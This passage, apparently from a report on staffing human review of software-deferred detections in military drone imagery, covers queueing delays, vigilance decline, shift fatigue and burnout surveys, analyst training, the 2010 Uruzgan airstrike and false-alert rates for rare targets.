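| Each analyst has a separate queue | 270 seconds |
| Two analysts share a queue | 116 seconds |
| Four analysts share a queue | 46 seconds |
| Eight analysts share a queue, with twice the cases | 16 seconds |

The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains the gain with a single server. The average delay depends on spare capacity, while the number of cases in the system depends only on utilization. A server that is twice as fast and has twice the work is therefore just as busy, but it has twice the spare capacity, so its average delay is half as long. Pooling adds no capacity, however, so combining two overloaded pairs produces an overloaded group of four.

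The calculation assumes that any analyst can review any case equally fast. An analyst who does not know the area may need to look at yesterday's picture first. If sharing a queue raised the average review time from 90 seconds to about 102, cases would wait as long for the pool of four as for the separate pairs, and the analysts would spend more of their time reviewing.

RAND considered the same choice across all the ground stations. It thought a single pool was possible in principle but preferred one at each station, so that analysts would stay familiar with the targets and reporting rules of the areas they served. The waiting times support this preference. Joining two desks of four analysts into one of eight saves 30 seconds a case, and a little unfamiliarity would slow analysts by at least that much.

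### Deadlines and priority

Whether a wait of 46 seconds or 14 minutes matters depends on what the imagery shows. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 12 kilometres in a quarter of an hour, so a patrol that gets a correct answer by then may learn only where the truck used to be. The delay matters less for an aircraft parked in a shelter, which may still be there the next day.

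A queue with a tolerable average wait can still make many cases late. Under the M/M/c model, the share of cases that wait longer than a time T is the chance of having to wait at all multiplied by e^(−spare capacity × T). For a five-minute limit, this gives about 2 percent of cases late at a 10 percent deferral rate, 21 percent at 12 percent and 68 percent at 13 percent.

Reviewing urgent cases first keeps their wait short even when the queue is long. Suppose a fifth of cases are urgent and analysts finish the case they have open before taking the next urgent one. At a 10 percent deferral rate, urgent cases wait an average of 13 seconds and the rest 54 seconds. At 13 percent, urgent cases wait 26 seconds and the rest nearly 18 minutes. Giving urgent cases priority shifts waiting to the rest without changing the overall average. It also works only while urgent cases are a minority, and every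 customer has a reason to call their own cases urgent.

Emergency telephone services use the same method. Green and colleagues give the example of a police line that responds immediately to a report of gunfire and puts a noisy party in the queue. There the caller has described the problem, but the software has to rank a deferred case before anyone has looked at it, using a label it has already scored as doubtful. An object listed at the bottom as a possible tractor may be a launcher. Location and time are safer grounds for ranking than the label, since the software can locate an object even when it cannot identify it.

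A review queue needs a separate rule for cases that expire, because detections stay in the queue until someone reviews or removes them. Callers hang up when they tire of waiting, and Green and colleagues stress that even a little of this changes how a queue behaves, because it stops the queue from growing without limit. In the 30-minute surge, suppose that every case becomes worthless after ten minutes. If analysts work strictly in order of arrival, about 80 cases will have expired by the time someone opens them, and each takes 90 seconds that could have been spent on a fresh case. If the software removes cases as they expire, only about 13 are lost and the analysts reach the rest in time. In practice the difference would be less clear-cut, since arrivals and review times vary. The software should also log the removed cases as unreviewed, so that nobody later mistakes its label for an analyst's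 judgment.

Neither dropping cases nor reordering them reduces the number arriving for review. The software could also defer fewer cases as the queue grows, which would reduce that number but let more of its doubtful labels through unreviewed.

### When the analysts' speed changes

All of these figures hold the review time at 90 seconds however long the queue becomes. Analysts who can see 40 cases waiting will probably hurry. To keep up with the surge of 240 cases an hour, the four analysts would have to cut their reviews to 60 seconds. On the invented accuracy curve used earlier, they would misjudge about 26 of the 120 cases in that half-hour instead of 22. No backlog would form, so a supervisor who watched only the length of the queue would conclude that the unit had coped.

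Some of those errors create more work, so hurrying can lengthen the queue later. Call-centre managers distinguish calls that settle the customer's problem from calls that lead to another, and a hasty review can likewise lead to a query from the customer or a second look. If one case in ten returned once, the four analysts would face 132 cases an hour instead of 120, and the average wait would rise from 46 seconds to 83.

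Analysts also slow down when they have been busy for too long. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, built a model in which an operator's speed depends on recent workload. They had in mind, among others, people supervising drones. The operator's state is a number x between 0 and 1 that follows the equation:

dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ

Here b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while idle, and τ sets how long past work affects x. Steady work pushes x towards 1, and rest lets it fall. The time needed for the next task depends on x. In an earlier experiment with human operators, Savla and Frazzoli had found that task time followed a U-shaped curve. People were slow when they had little to do, faster under a moderate load and slower again under a heavy one. This fits the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old finding in psychology that performance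 improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

They then asked when the operator should receive the next task. Their rule releases a task only when x is below a fixed threshold and otherwise makes the operator rest, even if other tasks are waiting. They proved that no other release rule can keep the queue stable at a higher arrival rate. If performance falls steeply enough at high workload, the operator can also sustain a higher arrival rate under this rule than by working without a break.

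Short rests between cases can increase the number an analyst completes. In a hypothetical example, an analyst takes 80 seconds per case when busy no more than 80 percent of the time, but 120 seconds when working without pause. Working nonstop, the analyst completes 30 cases an hour. With a 20-second rest after each 80-second review, the analyst completes 36.

If 33 cases arrive each hour, a fresh analyst keeps up easily and is busy about 73 percent of the time. But if a surge leaves a backlog and the analyst works through it without a break, the pace drops to 30 an hour, below the arrival rate, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. With enforced rests, the backlog shrinks by three cases an hour. In this model, telling analysts to pause while cases are waiting might sometimes be right, though it would look wrong to most supervisors.

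This theory covers only one operator who receives identical tasks at regular intervals, and it addresses speed but not accuracy. It assumes that the operator's pace depends on past work and not on how many tasks are waiting, so it leaves out any hurrying that a visible queue may cause. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey, describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who looked for schedules that keep the queue stable while the operator works as little of the time as possible. Neither result gives a threshold for imagery analysts. A unit could look for one in its own logs by plotting review times, and errors on cases with known answers, against how busy each analyst had been over the previous hour.

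## How attention declines during a watch

An analyst's performance can also decline when there is very little work to do. In the Second World War, Royal Air Force crews used airborne radar to search for surfaced submarines, and on long patrols the operators missed echoes they should have seen. Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, wanted to know how long one person could usefully watch the screen. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, designed a laboratory test based on the job and published the results in 1948.

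Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face at one step a second, with a hundred steps to a full circle. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and participants pressed a key when they noticed. Twelve double jumps came in each half-hour, at irregular intervals of 45 seconds to ten minutes. Over a two-hour watch (a period of monitoring without a break), participants caught about 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 percent in the second, and 72 or 73 percent in each of the last two.

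As a watch goes on, people detect fewer signals or take longer to respond to them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In most laboratory tasks the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

### What makes the decline worse

In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled the results of earlier experiments to find out under what conditions observers lose sensitivity during a watch. Three features of the task mattered, according to *The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* (2002), a Texas Tech University thesis. One was the event rate, the number of items an observer has to inspect each minute, whether or not they are targets. Another was whether the observer could see everything needed for the judgment at once or had to compare each item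 with a standard held in memory. The third was whether the judgment was sensory, such as comparing the lengths of two lines, or cognitive, such as checking numbers. Sensory tasks usually show the larger decline.

Memory load is the easiest of these factors for a military unit to change. An analyst looking for a particular launcher may have to compare each case with a remembered outline. If the review software shows a reference picture beside the case, the analyst can compare the two directly. The experiments suggest this would help over a long session, although they used much simpler stimuli than aerial imagery.

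*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested how event rate and signal rarity affect detection, in an experiment at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Network defense resembles deferral because intrusion-detection software flags suspicious traffic liberally and human defenders decide which flags are real attacks. In the simpler experimental task, 24 volunteers watched rows of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and pressed a key when the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 percent of updates contained a match. The table gives the percentage of matches that each group of six people detected.

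| Updates a minute | Share with a match | Minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96 | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| 8 | 5% | 88 | 96 | 96 | 75 |
| 16 | 20% | 77 | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| 16 | 5% | 60 | 60 | 58 | 44 |

Doubling the event rate lowered average detection from 89 to 66 percent. Making matches rarer lowered it from 83 to 72 percent, mostly in the group that also had the faster event rate. Across all four groups, detection stayed at about 80 percent for half an hour and then fell to 69 percent.

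These results show that rare signals and a fast pace lower detection throughout the watch. They are much weaker evidence that either one makes the decline steeper, because the groups' declines did not differ significantly. The groups were also very small. With 8 updates a minute and 5 percent matches, each person had only four matches to find in ten minutes, so the drop from 96 to 75 percent was five more missed matches among six people.

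### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed multiple theories of the decrement since Mackworth (Fraulini, 2017, *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*). The most influential came from Joel Warm and his colleagues, who argued that monitoring is hard work and that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. The theory predicts that harder tasks will produce larger declines and that observers will get worse at telling targets from non-targets. It also predicts that rest will help, and perhaps a switch to work that uses other abilities. Participants in standard vigilance experiments usually rate the workload as high and report more distress afterwards, which supports the theory.

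Other psychologists argue that monitoring is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. If they are right, the decline should be large in easy, monotonous tasks and smaller in more interesting ones. Two drone simulations fit this prediction. When participants only had to detect threat warnings, their performance declined over about half an hour. In a follow-up, participants could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and performance did not decline.

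Depletion and boredom are explanations of why attention fails. Researchers also debate how this failure affects an observer's answers. Observers may adopt a stricter response criterion, demanding more evidence before they report a target, perhaps because they have learned that targets are rare. They may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to distinguish targets from non-targets. Or they may lapse, briefly taking in nothing, however obvious the target.

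Suppose the hit rate of the cautious analyst in the earlier example drops from 75 to 65 percent late in the watch. The false-alarm rate then depends on what has changed, as these invented figures show.

| What has changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 75% | 12.5% |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 65% | 7.5% |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 65% | 19.5% |
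| Lapses on 13% of cases, which the analyst passes as empty | 65% | 10.8% |

A supervisor who counted only hits could not tell these apart. The usual formula for sensitivity can also mislead. In the last row it gives a d′ of 1.62, down from 1.82, although the analyst's sensitivity is unchanged on every case that gets any attention. Some of the sensitivity losses in older experiments may therefore have been lapses of attention.

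Researchers can separate the three by varying how strong the signal is and plotting how often people report it at each strength. The result is a psychometric curve, which often has this form:

P(yes) = g + (1 − g − l) ÷ [1 + e^(−s(x − m))]

Here x is the signal's strength and m is the strength at the curve's midpoint, which rises when the observer becomes stricter. The slope s falls when sensitivity falls. The lapse rate l sets how far below 100 percent the curve levels off, even for unmistakable signals. The rate at which people say yes when there is almost nothing to see is g.

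McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual vigilance task. They found evidence for a stricter response criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary on their paper, reanalysed existing results from 553 people on a different test and concluded that only the changes in criterion and lapses were general causes of the decrement.

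Later experiments by McCarley, Yamani and researchers connected to them reached similar conclusions. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence that lapses increased and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only very weak ("anecdotal") evidence that sensitivity fell. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles (2023) also found a change in how often people guessed. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran a replication with methods registered in advance, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, and attributed most of the decline to changes in criterion and lapses.

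The evidence against a large loss of sensitivity is therefore fairly good for short tests with simple stimuli. It doesn't show whether depletion or boredom is responsible, since either could make people lapse. For a unit, though, whether analysts miss targets because of a strict criterion or because of lapses may matter more than the underlying cause. A supervisor can correct a strict criterion by asking analysts to report more doubtful cases. Neither that instruction nor sharper imagery will help with lapses, because an analyst can miss even a truck in plain view during one.

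### Watches that resemble surveillance

The clock test was developed because of radar operators, but the decline has been hard to reproduce in realistic radar work. In a 1977 report, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, noted that the typical curve came almost entirely from simple tasks. The report cites an early critic, Elliott, who wrote that the curve had never appeared in close simulations of radar or asdic (sonar) search. He wrote that performance sometimes declined slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not decline.

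A year later the FAA published an experiment that did find a decline. Fifty-two people monitored a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with sixteen targets always on the screen and ten changes to detect in each half-hour. As the session went on, they took significantly longer to notice the changes. An analyst who responds more slowly can lose track of a moving vehicle.

The closest published experiment to watching drone video is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011). Sixteen civilian and military employees at an Air Force base watched simulated video of continuous, ordinary street life from two fixed cameras over city intersections. About 18 times in each 45-minute session, or once every two and a half minutes, someone did one of eleven suspicious things. Half of these incidents lasted less than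 about 11 seconds.

Hits fell between the first 15 minutes and the second, then partly recovered in the third. False alarms also fell and then rose. Hits and false alarms that move together suggest a change in criterion more than a change in sensitivity, although French and colleagues did not test this. Participants rated the workload at about 34 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for a fast letter-detection test they had taken beforehand, and they felt less engaged after the video than before it. These ratings fit boredom better than exhaustion.

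Scores on the letter test also did not predict who would do well with the video. Sixteen people are too few to show that such tests are useless, but a unit should be wary of using them to choose analysts.

In a longer simulation, 131 University of Central Florida students each supervised four drones for two hours. Among other tasks, they judged still images in which software had marked the tanks it identified as hostile. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and gun barrels. Participants had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike. The software's advice was right 60 percent of the time for half the students and 87 percent of the time for the other half.

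With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks was fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. With the more reliable software the decline was smaller and shorter. On an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, accuracy held up better in the second hour. Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

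The researchers suspect that low workload delayed the decline, which normally starts much earlier. They attribute the late recovery to motivation, since the students could see the drones approaching the ends of their routes. If so, the students still had some capacity left at the end of the second hour, which is hard to reconcile with a simple depletion theory. Accuracy also varied sharply between 15-minute blocks during the first hour, so the particular images in each block may explain some of the pattern.

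Hours of low workload produce a different kind of lapse. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hart had participants supervise four unmanned vehicles for four hours. She analysed complete data from 30 people, 43 percent of whom had military experience. One target appeared each hour, and the vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. The task required people to act for about 2 percent of the time, but they were active for 11 percent because they replanned routes and ordered extra searches.

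Video recordings showed that participants gave the screen their full attention for 34 percent of the time. They watched it while doing something else for 22 percent and ignored it for the remaining 44 percent. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

Across all 30 people, those who paid more attention to the screen tended to score better, though the relationship was only marginally significant. The person with the best score paid full attention for 75 percent of the session. But distraction didn't always harm performance. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument but checked the screen roughly 42 times an hour, and three of the eight top performers paid less attention than average.

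The results are better evidence about attention than about missed targets. Hart did not compare detection from hour to hour, and one new target each hour was probably too few for that comparison. Her participants also had phones, magazines and an internet connection beside them by design. The runner-up checked the display every 86 seconds, which worked because nothing in the scenario happened quickly. Someone who checked French and colleagues' street scenes that rarely would have missed most of the incidents.

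Elliott's objection therefore still has some force. In the more realistic simulations, the decline starts later than Mackworth found or reverses before the end, and it varies with the task. None of these experiments used working exploitation crews, and public sources do not show how an analyst's detection rate changes over a real shift.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour on the clock test with half an hour of rest kept up their initial level of detection. British experiments with prison footage suggest that a watch can be longer. According to RAND, Tickner and colleagues found that sessions of about an hour worked best. When they doubled the session, performance dropped in the second hour, and when they cut it to half an hour, there was no measurable gain. In a later survey, security camera operators gave 30 to 90 minutes as a desirable length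 for a watch.

The difference may come from what people were watching. A pointer ticking round a blank dial gives an observer nothing to think about, while prison footage shows people doing things. Drone video of an empty road at night is probably closer to the clock, and video of a busy market closer to the prison footage. A unit might therefore start with one-hour watches and shorten them when little is happening. This is a guess based on the two experiments, and nobody has tested it on analysts.

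Breaks leave less time for review. In the invented example, if four analysts each take ten minutes off every hour, each has 50 minutes for 45 minutes of work, so they can still keep up with 120 cases. But with less spare capacity, the average wait rises from 46 seconds to about three and a half minutes. A unit that cannot accept the longer wait needs a fifth analyst or a lower deferral rate.

Rotating analysts between jobs takes less analyst time. If a fifth analyst watches a live feed while the other four review cases, and the watcher swaps with a different reviewer every hour, each analyst watches the feed for one hour in five and four people are always reviewing cases. If depletion causes the decline in attention, reviewing may let the watcher recover. If boredom causes it, the change of task should help.

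Some context is lost when analysts rotate, because the incoming analyst does not yet know what is normal on the feed. An overlap of a few minutes, in which the outgoing analyst explains what has been happening, would reduce this loss but take a little analyst time from the queue. Rotations should not be scheduled during an engagement, when a handover could leave soldiers on the ground without a watcher who knows the scene.

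### Alarms and stimulants

Software might also rouse analysts whose attention is failing. French and colleagues describe a 45-minute laboratory task in which St. John and Risser tested this in 2007. An icon appeared for 400 milliseconds every two seconds, and participants watched for truck icons slightly larger than the rest. Whenever they missed one, they heard either an alarm or a string of spoken digits that they had to put in order.

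The alarm and the digit tasks each cut misses by about 30 percent, and the people whose performance declined most without help benefited most. Participants found the alarm more frustrating, but the digit tasks sometimes made people miss a truck that appeared while they were doing them.

French and colleagues used similar interventions with their street scenes and found no benefit. They concluded that an effective system might have to monitor the operator's physiology and intervene when attention falls. Their alarms and mental tasks came at random times instead of after a miss, which may explain the result. The experiment may also have been too small. Only eight people tried each intervention, with about 18 incidents apiece, so a real 30 percent reduction in misses could easily have gone undetected.

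A unit cannot copy St. John and Risser's method directly, because on a real feed nobody knows at the time that an analyst has missed something. Their triggers stood in for a sensor that would detect failing attention. Such a sensor may be feasible, since Sawyer and colleagues cite an earlier simulated cyber watch in which blinking and pupil size changed as detection declined. In a review queue, a unit could use a simpler trigger by including seeded cases with known answers and suggesting a break to an analyst who gets one wrong.

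Feedback on seeded cases alone might help. In an Army-funded experiment, participants moved through a videogame patrol looking for signs of roadside bombs, and some learned immediately whether each response was right. Those people found more targets and responded faster. Detection did not decline during the training or a later test without feedback, although participants became less engaged and more distressed. Analysts cannot get such feedback on ordinary cases, whose true answers may never be known.

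Caffeine can help too. As little as 32 milligrams, about the amount in a can of cola, has improved detection in a listening test and shortened response times in a visual one. Soldiers who clear roads of bombs already use energy drinks, cigarettes and other stimulants to cope with the strain of monitoring.

### Does the decline carry over to case review?

Most vigilance experiments resemble watching a live feed more than working through deferred cases. An incident on a feed can pass while the analyst's attention is elsewhere, but a deferred case stays open until the analyst answers it.

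Cases also arrive more slowly at a review desk than events do in the laboratory. If four analysts share 120 cases an hour, each gets one every two minutes. St. John and Risser showed an icon every two seconds, and even Sawyer and colleagues' slow display updated 8 times a minute. A high event rate is one of the conditions that make sensitivity fall, so analysts at a moderately busy desk should lose less sensitivity than laboratory observers. But their judgments are often sensory, which suggests a larger decline. Telling a truck from a shed in a blurred image is more like the difficult tank task than like counting diamonds.

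A lapse would also look different at a review desk. In a vigilance test, an observer who lapses does nothing, and the experimenter records a miss. An analyst who lapses may instead leave the case open for longer, which adds to the queue and will show up in the unit's log of review times. Or the analyst may accept the software's label without examining the picture, which may look like efficient work.

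There is little direct evidence. The best comes from the students who judged tanks, whose accuracy declined. Their task was the closest in this literature to deferral, because software marked objects and a person confirmed or rejected the marks. But the students were untrained and had several other tasks to do, and their 20-second limit was much shorter than the 90 seconds in the invented example.

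Some decline is reasonable to expect in a queue of difficult images, probably after the first 45 minutes and not in the first 15. This is inferred from one simulation, so it is a better guide to when to look for a decline than to how long a session should last. A unit that compares seeded cases from the start and end of its sessions should use the same mix of easy and hard cases in both. Otherwise, errors caused by a run of hazy images late in the session could be mistaken for fatigue.

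## Shift work, chat traffic and burnout in exploitation crews

An analyst can start a watch already tired after a week of night shifts or a year without a break from operations, and a short rest away from the screen will not make up for that. The best public evidence on this longer-term fatigue comes from the US Air Force's worldwide exploitation network, the Distributed Common Ground System, which includes the ground stations RAND visited. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025), the network is the service's primary system for analysing surveillance data.

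### Hours, sleep and exhaustion

In 2011 Air Force researchers surveyed 411 people who exploited intelligence in the network, 152 who maintained its equipment, and 200 support and logistics airmen at the same bases. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout, Clinical Distress* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports how many in each group scored above the thresholds on standard questionnaires.

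| Above the threshold for | Exploitation | Equipment support | Other airmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional exhaustion | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Cynicism about work | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| Clinical distress | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Elsewhere, the report gives 27 percent for cynicism in exploitation crews and 7 percent for distress among the other airmen, without explaining the difference. It also gives 24 percent for exhaustion, apparently calculated by dividing the same 97 people by all 411 respondents, including those who skipped the questions.

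The average response rate in participating units was about 30 percent. Exhausted people may have been too busy to answer, or especially keen to. If nobody who ignored the survey was exhausted, the true rate of exhaustion would be about 8 percent, so the survey is better evidence that exhaustion exists than of how common it is.

When asked what caused their stress, exploitation crews most often named long hours and too few people, followed by management problems such as extra duties and inadequate training. They also mentioned fighting a war from a home base and then going home to their families. Few said violent footage was the main cause.

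The odds of high exhaustion were about twice as high for people on evening or night shifts as for day workers. They were also twice as high for people who worked 50 hours or more a week, and five and a half times as high for those who slept four hours or less before work. These are associations from a single survey, and short sleep may be partly a result of exhaustion and distress, which can keep people awake.

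Violent footage seems to matter more than the crews' own lists suggest. The 32 people with the highest exposure to on-screen combat had 3.9 times the odds of exhaustion of those with low exposure, although the exposure questionnaire was experimental and the estimate is imprecise. According to a recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, rotating shifts, long hours and long tenure are more strongly associated with distress than exposure is. The review gives the same exposure rates as the 2011 survey, but the survey's odds do not support the review's ranking.

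*Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) analysed answers from 1,717 active-duty intelligence operators in a larger survey in 2016, which had a response rate of about a third. High exhaustion remained a problem, affecting 29 percent of the group. Sixty-one percent worked shifts and 19 percent worked more than 50 hours a week. Of those who answered the questions on sleep, 63 percent usually slept six hours or less before work and 48 percent did not feel adequately rested. Among shift workers, 37 percent had recently had difficulty driving to or from work, compared with 20 percent of day workers, and many blamed night shifts.

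Several respondents wrote that a recent move from 12-hour shifts to shorter ones had improved their sleep. Others asked for predictable schedules and for fewer phone calls, meetings and training sessions when they were trying to sleep.

A unit has to cover the same hours whether its shifts last twelve hours or eight. At 4.3 people per post, each analyst works about 3.3 twelve-hour shifts a week or 4.9 eight-hour shifts. The shorter shifts mean more commutes and an extra handover every day for the same weekly hours.

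None of these surveys tested whether tired analysts miss more targets. About 6 percent of the exploitation personnel in 2011 had a low sense of their own effectiveness, a share similar to that in the other groups, but people can feel effective while missing things. A unit that wants to know how night shifts affect detection would have to compare results on seeded cases by hour of the day and by hours worked that week.

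The surveys also describe crews that the Air Force has since reorganised. Carriere, in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, reports that in 2025 the network finished moving from crews tied to one aircraft type to teams that work on one problem with data from many sources. No comparable survey of the new teams appears to be public. These teams may spend less time staring at one feed, but they still have to staff night shifts.

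### The rest of the shift

Analysts on duty do more than look at images. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) includes a 25-year-old lieutenant's account of a 12-hour shift at the Langley ground station. He sat in front of ten overhead screens and followed as many as 30 chats, with a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. He called it "intense."

His job was probably closer to that of RAND's supervisor or communicator than that of the analyst watching the feed. In a crew too small to separate those jobs, though, one person has to do both.

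Lieutenant Colonel Paul Stump of Air Combat Command told Carriere that under the old arrangement analysts also spent hours writing products that often never became part of a larger intelligence picture. The unit's value depended on how many products it made, so it had little reason to make fewer.

No public source breaks down a shift by the minute, but in the invented example each analyst has 15 minutes an hour for everything other than review, and reports could quickly use that up. The cautious analyst described earlier reported 30 of 120 cases, including false alarms. If four such analysts share the cases, each writes seven or eight reports an hour. At two minutes a report, that takes all 15 minutes and leaves no time for chat, handovers or toilet breaks. Four ready analysts, who report 45 cases, would each need more than 22 minutes.

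### Still-imagery analysts on video

Training takes people away from the desks for longer. In *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (2017), Major Jennifer Hollock, an Air Force officer at the Air Command and Staff College, found that the service's formal courses for imagery analysts mostly taught them to read still pictures. Those who moved to drone video then took a certification of four to six weeks, almost all of it on the operations floor during real missions.

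Still-image and video analysts share some basic skills, such as recognising vehicles and noticing what has changed since yesterday. But a still-image analyst receives one image at a time, researches the place and builds a product to a looser deadline. A video analyst may watch an unchanging street for a whole shift, or have to tell a pilot within moments that there are civilians near the target.

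By the end of certification, an analyst had spent about 44 weeks in training. Trainees could not work without an instructor, so each of their seats required two people during those weeks. Video analysts also had to requalify on still imagery every 18 months, and their promotion tests covered many tasks they never performed. One deployed sergeant sat with still-imagery specialists after his video shift to learn enough to pass.

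Commanders wanted analysts who could switch between the two jobs as demand changed. Hollock writes that this "very rarely happens" and argues for a separate video specialism. She drew on interviews with four imagery specialists and her own experience, but did not compare the accuracy of specialists and generalists, so her account of the training schedule is better supported than her case for changing it.

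Deferral raises the same question, since reviewing single detections is more like still-imagery work than like following a live feed. An analyst with years on video might need some retraining to work the queue, and a still-imagery analyst might need less than one would expect from their job title.

### The Uruzgan airstrike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A Predator drone had been following the vehicles, which carried more than 30 civilians. The ground commander believed that they held insurgents coming to outflank his force. The vehicles were about seven miles from his force, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

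The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes a drone crew at an Air Force base in Nevada and video analysts, known as screeners, who watched the same video from Hurlburt Field in Florida. An air controller relayed information between the crew and the ground commander, so a screener's observation had to go through the crew and then the controller before it reached the commander, who would make the decision. The article adds that intercepted communications had described insurgents massing to attack.

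Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation. Observers had spotted two children near the vehicles before the strike, but the Predator crew led the ground commander to believe that everyone inside was an armed insurgent. U.S. Forces Afghanistan said in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) that drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. It also blamed the command posts above the ground commander for failing to give him evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

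General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The recommendations he approved included standard terminology for use under stress, which suggests that some words crews used had meant different things to different listeners. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010), which summarizes the findings, also lists discrepancies in experience levels.

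The command's published findings do not include information overload. Officials gave that explanation to Shanker and Richtel eleven months later. They said the crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and had lost track of solid reports that the group included children. An unnamed senior officer briefed on the inquiry said the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

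Overload is plausible, but it leaves two things unexplained. The ground commander had already let the situation develop for several hours, so there was time to check. An overloaded crew should also have missed evidence both for and against an attack, but according to the published findings, this crew discounted evidence that pointed to civilians. A busy crew may fall back on what it expects to see, so overload and expectation may have worked together. The published findings cannot show how much each contributed.

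More screeners might not have helped. As the night went on, the mission commander at Hurlburt became worried and "doubled up every position", an unusual step, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes*, which cites the investigation file. The extra people could watch the video more closely, but their observations still had to pass through the same crew in Nevada. A review desk could have the same weakness if its analysts' answers reach the customer through one overworked communicator.

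### What the losses do to the staffing count

With 17 analysts for four desks, and each away one week in seven, those present already work about 46 hours a week. Training raises that figure further. According to Hollock, training at the ground station takes up to 90 days and the video certification up to six weeks more, for a total of up to about 19 weeks. In the 2016 survey, 78 percent of active-duty operators had been in their current duties for two years or less. If everyone stayed equally long, a posting would last about two and a half years, and training would take up roughly 15 percent of it. That share is a rough estimate and probably too high, because some of those operators may only have changed jobs at the same site.

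With 15 percent of the roster in training and one week in seven away, the remaining analysts in the invented unit would each work about 54 hours a week. That would put them in the group that had twice the odds of exhaustion in the 2011 survey. The table shows the roster the unit would need to keep analysts to a 40-hour week.

| What the roster allows for | Analysts for four desks | People per post |
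|---|---|---|
| Cover only | 17 | 4.3 |
| One week in seven away | 20 | 4.9 |
| Also 15 percent in training | 23 | 5.8 |
| Also four hours a week of study and other duties | 26 | 6.4 |

A roster of 26 keeps only four people at the desks at a time. If chat and reports cut their review time from 45 minutes an hour to 36, those four can clear only 96 of the 120 cases that arrive each hour. A fifth desk would let the crew clear all 120, but it would leave no spare capacity for a surge and would raise the roster to about 32.

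The fifth seat could instead go to a communicator who answers messages for the four analysts. If that gave each analyst nine more minutes an hour for review, they would also clear 120 cases, and if it gave them more than nine, the communicator would be the better choice. After Uruzgan, though, a unit should be careful about putting another person between analyst and customer. The communicator could handle questions and requests while findings go out in the analysts' own words.

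## Why analysts dismiss alerts

Even a rested analyst with time to spare may stop taking alerts seriously if most of them are wrong. Alert fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly, less carefully or not at all after many false or unimportant ones. Much of the problem comes from how rare the targets are, though supervisors may blame the analyst's attitude or the quality of the software.

### Why most alerts about rare targets are false

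Suppose software examines 1,000 objects and 20 of them are real targets, a prevalence of 2 percent. It raises an alert on 90 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the other 980 objects. These figures are invented, like those in the running example. The software raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 15.5 percent of its 116 alerts are correct.

This share is the alerts' positive predictive value (PPV). With p for prevalence, and H and F for the hit and false-alarm rates as before:

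PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

| Prevalence | Alerts per 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 116 | 18 | 15.5% |
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 8% |

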